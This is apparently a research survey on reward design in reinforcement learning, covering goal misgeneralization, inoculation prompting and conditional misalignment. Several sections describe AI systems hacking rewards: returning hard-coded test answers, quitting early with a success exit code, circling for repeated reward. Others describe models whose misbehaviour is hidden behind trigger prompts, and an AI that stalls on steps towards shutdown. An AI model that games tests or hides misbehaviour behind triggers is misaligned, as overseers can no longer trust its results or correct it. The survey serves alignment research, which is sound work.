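- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a coin flip for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity.* If an apple is best and chocolate is worst, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as a banana.
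- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The worth u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, but without the average. The preferences determine the rewards up to a positive multiplier. Adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences, because the designer also compares histories of different lengths, including one in which nothing happens. The designer's preference between another uneventful step and stopping therefore determines the sign of that step's reward, which is what sent the agent into the trap.

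Some reasonable aims do not meet the conditions. For example, a taxi company might want to carry as many passengers as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average.

| Plan | Average passengers | Average energy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 50 | 14 | No |
| Coin flip: A or stay parked | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Coin flip: B or stay parked | 25 | 7 | Yes |

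The company prefers A to B, but it prefers the coin flip with B to the coin flip with A, which violates independence. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per unit of energy can't reproduce both preferences. To rank A above B, the penalty must be greater than the value of 7.5 passengers, but to rank the coin flips correctly, it must be smaller. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

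The company may also have no opinion on how many minutes of avoided delay would justify a slightly higher risk to a passenger. This violates completeness, whereas being indifferent would not. If the designer writes down a number anyway, the taxi will act on a preference that nobody holds.

A larger state can repair other violations. Suppose a robot may keep to the left or the right in corridors, but must choose the same side in all of them. The worth of keeping left in the second corridor then depends on what the robot did in the first, so a reward for single steps can express this rule only if the state records the earlier choice. The same repair works for the player who needed 20 points over two rounds.

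*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological needs also violate independence because each need sets a minimum, though it accepts that a formula can combine several needs into one number. Whether a minimum violates independence seems to depend on what it applies to. The small bird that needs 10 units of energy to survive the night could receive a reward of 1 for being alive in the morning, which satisfies independence. The taxi company's limit applies to an average over many days, so no reward for a single day can enforce it.

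So the objection is correct for many goals. Suitable numbers exist once the state is large enough, but the designer still has to find them.

### Four choices

To reward success, a designer has to decide what counts as achieving the goal. Developers often test AI-written code by running it on a few examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on solutions that just return the answer to the one test shown in the prompt, so they pass that test and fail almost everything else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which the program quits before any test runs and returns the exit code that normally signals success.

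The designer also has to decide how much reward to give for a near miss. If there is none, a robot arm may get no signal that it is getting closer, but if there is too much, the agent may settle for near misses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that learned the video game Private Eye from a reward function fitted to human judgments. The agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. The learned function apparently gave credit for almost catching the suspect, so the agent kept collecting reward without scoring in the game.

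Exceeding a goal may be better than just meeting it, worse, or no different. A household robot that should keep enough food for the week will buy far too much if it is rewarded for every item. If its reward is minus the distance between the amount it has and the amount needed, it will throw away any surplus, even food received as a gift. Giving the same reward for any sufficient amount avoids both mistakes, but would be wrong for a charity that wants to feed as many people as it can.

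Finally, rewards for different goals must be comparable if the agent pursues several goals at once or chooses between them. If the agent instead learns each goal separately and pursues whichever one it is given, doubling all the rewards for one goal doesn't change its behavior. A small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one that it can collect only once. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent was supposed to finish laps quickly and received rewards for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

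### Means mistaken for ends

The targets in the boat race were worth hitting only because they usually led towards the finish. Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding a means even slightly can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, here called waiting, preparation and success. Each time the agent tries to leave waiting, it has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching preparation, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to success, which gives a reward of 20 and returns it to waiting.

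| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting | 87% true reward, 13% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Success | 20 | 18.9 | 19.85 |

An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 1.12 per step, the best possible. Preparation has a true reward of −1 but a high value, because success comes next. Suppose the designer's reward function includes a little of this value, as in the last column. Under that function, moving on earns an average of 1.24 per step and staying in preparation earns 1.31. The agent therefore stays in preparation and earns a true reward of −1 at every step.

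Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the share of value is, if the reward for success is large enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave. The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to.

Such a mixture can easily arise when people judge behaviour. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about their health. An assistant that treats the choice as a matter of taste will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier dessert. If people compare single steps by where they lead, but the program is built to fit comparisons of immediate rewards, it learns the value function and outputs it as the reward. Mistaking an exact optimal advantage for a reward would not change the best policy, because using the advantage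 this way amounts to potential-based shaping.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn no more reward. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's reward function gives credit for each short success, and cured patients leave, the AI could repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Similarly, an AI system that receives credit for each step towards shutting down could keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

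The therapist and shutdown examples are thought experiments, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

### Right rewards, wrong goal

A reward function can be correct in every training run without determining which goal the agent learns. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the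 wrong goal.

If a coin is always in cell 5 of the corridor, "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" earn the same reward in every run, so more training of the same kind wouldn't help an agent distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and applies it to systems that people train to be honest. Even if the evaluators judge every answer in training correctly, a system may learn to give the answers they would approve of instead of the answers it believes. These answers differ only when the evaluators would make a mistake.

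One remedy is to include situations in training where the goals differ. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough. But a designer who doesn't know which wrong goal the agent might learn won't know which situations to include.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting the training program look for situations where pursuing the wrong goal earns much less reward. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. Ignoring delays and lucky encounters, a mouse that goes to the cheese scores 1 on average and a mouse that goes to the corner scores 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it can produce either mouse. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the first mouse still scores 1 and the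 second scores 0.

Their alternative measures the agent's regret in each maze, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. A second part of the training program, called the adversary, picks the mazes where regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would show it only those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its average score is also within 0.01 of the best possible for any mixture of the available mazes.

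They compared this approach with ordinary training on randomly sampled mazes in three tasks:

- *Cheese in the corner*, as above.
- *Cheese on a dish*, where the cheese and the dish are usually in the same place, and the mouse might learn to look for the dish.
- *Keys and chests*, where the mouse needs keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. The test mazes have 10 keys and only 3 chests.

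In each task, they varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried none. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. With regret-based training, 1% was enough in the first task, and some versions needed less. The most advanced version could edit mazes and had access to the best possible return in each. It learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero.

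In practice, a training program has to estimate the best possible return, and the main failure came from estimating it too low. One version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the maze. In mazes with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. The adversary then selected too few of the mazes the agent needed, and regret-based training with maze editing did worse than ordinary training. The method also can't amplify situations that never occur, so when there were no distinguishing mazes at the start, it worked only if the edits could create some.

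Both the proof and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in unusual situations. This is a strong assumption because designers are most likely to overlook those situations. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary may train the agent thoroughly on the mistake.

### The order of training matters

Language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, so the final reward function may not determine what they pursue in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simple agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on two in sequence.

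Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a new colour or shape, in 100 runs per pair. The agents had not been trained on how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object one score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

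The agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. Those trained on one object and then another continued to value features of the first, even those the second didn't have. If the objects shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agents value that feature more and learn less about the new one.

Their explanation resembles theories of how animals learn associations. An object's worth to the agent is the sum of the worths of its features, and training raises the worths of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1 and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a worth of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already provides 0.5, so red and diamond each gain 0.25 to reach the target.

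| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent in the last row trained most recently on a red diamond, but if it meets a blue cross and a blue diamond, it will prefer the cross. An agent that had trained only on the red diamond would prefer the blue diamond, even though both agents had the same final reward function.

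Brown and Young's full model lets features differ in how easily the agent learns them and in how much it confuses them with one another. They fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences overall. The study used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once.

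### Changing the instruction instead of the answer

The prompt usually states a language model's goal. If the training examples contain bad answers, a developer can correct the answers or, with less work, use inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt to ask for the bad answers. Like hindsight experience replay, this method keeps the recorded behaviour and changes the goal.

Suppose a model trains on programs that pass one test and fail on all other inputs. If the prompt asks for a correct program, the model learns to cheat when people want one. If the prompt asks for a program that passes only the given test, the model learns to follow instructions from the same programs. After training, the developer goes back to the ordinary prompt.

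Wichers and colleagues trained a small language model this way on solutions that all cheated. Training with any of the four inoculation prompts made the model cheat less and produce more correct solutions than training with ordinary prompts. With two of them, it also produced more correct solutions than before training, probably because it had learned to write valid code and follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as to avoid a particular programming language, worked much worse. The method also reduced excessive agreement with users, abusive language and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

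A prompt that makes the original model misbehave more tends to work better as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the prompts at all. The wording can matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution is correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it is. The developer also has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

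In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal letters. They think the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

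They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. A training prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the bad behaviour in unrelated conversations, although the model still wrote insecure code.

Developers can use similar prompts in reinforcement learning. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* tells the model that exploiting weak tests is helpful because it shows the developers where the tests fail. The paper reports that finetuning a model on synthetic documents instead does not protect it against emergent misalignment from such exploits.

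### Behaviour behind a trigger

A model that has learned to misbehave on request should still do so when asked after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two models exploited a loophole almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. This would be a minor problem if only that exact prompt had this effect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a behavior trained with one instruction can also appear with other prompts. They took training examples that normally make GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes claim to be Hitler, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), most of the resulting models made the claim in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. With the training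 instruction, the models made the claim nearly every time. They also made it fairly often when the prompt told them to be funny when roleplaying, and even when it told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

One possible explanation is that networks generalize between similar goals, as universal value function approximators do, and so carry bad behaviour over to prompts that share only some words with the training prompt. But the effect depends on the wording. With a different inoculation prompt for the same examples, only prompts that closely resembled it triggered the bad behaviour.

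The way the model trains also affects how often the inoculation prompt later causes misaligned answers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When it trained on answers it had written itself, the prompt later caused misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's answers together with the reasoning behind them reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

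These results may explain why inoculation has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% with inoculation during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and reasoning. But Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so they may still misbehave when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning themselves.

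More ordinary remedies can hide misalignment too. When 20% of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This reduced misaligned answers almost to zero, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled a coding task. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to test the right prompts.

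In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to use the dependence on prompts. Their training prompts described the person or program that would judge the answer. In one task, a model had to say whether a user's solution to a simple addition problem was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong solution earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, which measured how easily the judge was fooled. During training, the prompt stated the value of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so accepting a wrong solution earned more whenever s was above 1. After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that the judge couldn't be fooled at all.

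The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong solutions on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. In a second task, models were trained on politically slanted answers. When the training prompts stated the slant and the test prompt asked for none, the models gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without such labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

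### Enough instead of as much as possible

A designer who is unsure that the reward function is right might limit how hard the agent pursues it. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* points out that most biological needs have a satisfactory range. A hungry animal, for example, looks for food, eats and then stops. An AI system with easily reached goals of this kind would have much less reason to gather resources and power that are useful for almost any purpose. The essay also proposes that an outside controller could strengthen or weaken an AI system's goals, much as simple brain circuits regulate hunger.

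A bounded reward does not necessarily limit an agent's effort. Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 1 if there is enough food on Sunday and nothing extra for a surplus. If it buys the planned amount, unexpected guests create a 16% chance of running short, and each extra bag of food halves that chance. The expected reward is 0.84 with no extra bags, then 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and so on. It never reaches 1, so a robot that maximizes it never stops buying. If the designer subtracts 0.015 from the reward for each extra bag, the robot stops after three, but the designer then has to choose the right penalty too.

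The designer could instead let the robot carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Buying two extra bags would be enough, but so would buying everything in the shop. The rule gives the robot no reason to choose or avoid the extreme plan.

A limit helps when the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. If the agent in Montezuma's Revenge received credit for the top rung only once per game, it would gain no more reward by staying there. But the state would have to record whether the agent had already received the credit, much as it can include an animal's hunger. A limit also does not correct the goal itself. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still go there if it wants only a little cheese.

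A commenter on the essay asks why ordinary reinforcement learning on a state that includes hunger wouldn't be enough. The essayist replies by citing an experiment in which animals were deprived of salt for the first time in their lives. They immediately sought out salty water they had previously disliked, though they had never had a chance to learn what to do in that state. Another commenter thinks the animals may have imagined how the water would taste. Either way, they adapted to a new goal without retraining, and an agent would need to do the same if a controller kept changing its goals.

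The essay suggests learning values for several reward functions and adding them in whatever proportions the controller wants. Such sums are exact only while the policy stays fixed, as the corridor with rewards at both ends showed. Mixing the policies themselves can be worse. A reader gives the example of a driver who can turn left or right at an intersection, where the average of the two turns is useless. The essay calls the evidence that such control would work in large systems speculative.

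People also find ways around their own limits. According to the essay, many would probably remove the mechanism that makes pleasure fade as they get used to it, if they could. An AI system that could adjust its own targets might do something similar, unless it judged the change by its previous targets.
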